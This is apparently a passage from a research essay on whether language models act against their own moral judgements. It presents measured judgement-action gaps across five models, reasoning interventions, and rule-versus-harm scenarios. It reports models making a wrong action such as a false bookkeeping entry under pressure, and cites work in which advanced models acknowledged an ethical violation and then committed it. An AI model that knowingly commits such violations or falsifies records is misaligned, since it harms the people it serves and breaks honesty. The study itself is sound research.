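Here A is the probability of the wrong option when the model acts, and J is the probability of that option when the model judges. A′ and J′ are the same probabilities for the twin without the pressure.

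| Model | Average E | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.018 | 0.008 to 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.028 | 0.020 to 0.036 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.001 | −0.007 to 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.008 | −0.023 to 0.009 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | −0.001 | −0.011 to 0.008 |

All five models moved strongly towards the wrong action when ordered to take it, so the test can detect a large gap. The gaps it found under pressure were less than three percentage points.

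The most informative comparison is between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ai2's Tulu 3. Both start from the same Llama-3.1 weights, which were trained to predict text, but the two developers gave them different post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Only Meta's model has the gap, so the shared weights alone don't determine whether a model has it. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim to know which part of the post-training matters. Tulu 3 already showed no gap after the first stage of its post-training, but the two procedures differ in their data, their methods and much else.

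A model can have no gap and still behave badly, for example if it judges that making the false entry is right and then makes it. The result for Qwen2.5 is less clear than it appears in the table, because its behaviour in the most tempting scenarios varied too much to show whether it has a gap.

### Thinking before acting

A model might act against the verdict it would give because it hasn't formed that verdict yet. If so, asking it to think first should help. Reblitz-Richardson asked the two models with a gap to reason about what was at stake before acting, and compared this with asking them to restate the situation in detail. Reasoning lowered the probability of the wrong option by 0.35 in Llama-3.1 and by 0.08 in OLMo-3, whose reasoning usually reached the length limit. Reasoning also lowered that probability in the twins, where there was no pressure to resist.

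This result need not contradict the finding about pseudo-deliberation, even though both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because they measured different things. Rakshit and colleagues compared answers about ten values with freely written advice, so a model could score worse just by concentrating on the considerations that mattered most. Reblitz-Richardson compared one verdict with one choice from the same options, which is a better test of whether reasoning brings actions into line with verdicts. The result also makes akrasia a less likely explanation of the original gap, because an akratic agent has already reached a verdict, so more time to reach one isn't what it needs.

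Bringing actions into line with verdicts isn't always an improvement. In another 264 scenarios, following a written rule requiring approval would harm someone who isn't present, and the agent could prevent the harm by openly breaking the rule. Reasoning made OLMo-3 and gpt-oss-20b more likely to follow the rule. Llama-3.1 moved towards contacting the person who could give approval, which respects the rule but comes too late to prevent the harm.

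gpt-oss-20b protected the third party by breaking the rule in 54% of the scenarios that could be compared when it answered without reasoning, and in 25% after reasoning. When it was asked separately for a judgement, its answer matched the choice it had made after reasoning in 25 of 31 clear cases. So reasoning seems to have made it more coherent but less likely to protect the third party. Reblitz-Richardson checked ten of the scenarios by hand and would have broken the rule in nine. More reasoning might likewise lead the bookkeeping system to give up the plan that protects the staff.

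### Other findings and newer models

Reblitz-Richardson, Strakhov and Claude (2025) asked nine models what someone should do in a dilemma, then gave them tools to act in it. The models' actions differed from their judgements in 47.6% of 351 pairs. But each model answered each form of a dilemma only once, and nobody measured how often it would have changed its answer if asked the same question again. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from moving from judgement to action.

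Reblitz-Richardson also cites work by Lynch and colleagues (2025), in which some of the most advanced models of the time acknowledged an ethical violation in their own reasoning and then committed it. This is closer to akrasia in one respect, because the model acknowledges the violation and commits it in the same run. However, a model can admit that a step is unethical and still conclude that it should take it, in which case it would be acting on its own verdict.

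The results may not carry over to the strongest models of October 2026, none of which appear in the four main studies. Gemma2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and most of the other models are small. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger models, but some of the failings they describe are milder in larger models. When one button filled the recent history, Gemma2 2B chose it in up to 96% of cases even though another had given higher rewards. Gemma2 27B did so in only 14%, though it was still greedy. In the study of advice, the most recent model, Gemini-3-Flash, was the only one whose advice matched its stated values better after reasoning.

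Factors other than size and date also matter, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 are the same size and started from the same weights. The gpt-oss-20b result covers only how the model acts without reasoning, which isn't how people normally use it. A newer model would need its own test, which could be more direct. While the model is playing Dana, researchers could ask it what it ought to do all things considered, then let it act in the same run. If it kept concluding that it ought to enter 38 but kept entering 29, and if its verdicts usually guided what it did elsewhere, it would be hard to avoid calling it akratic.
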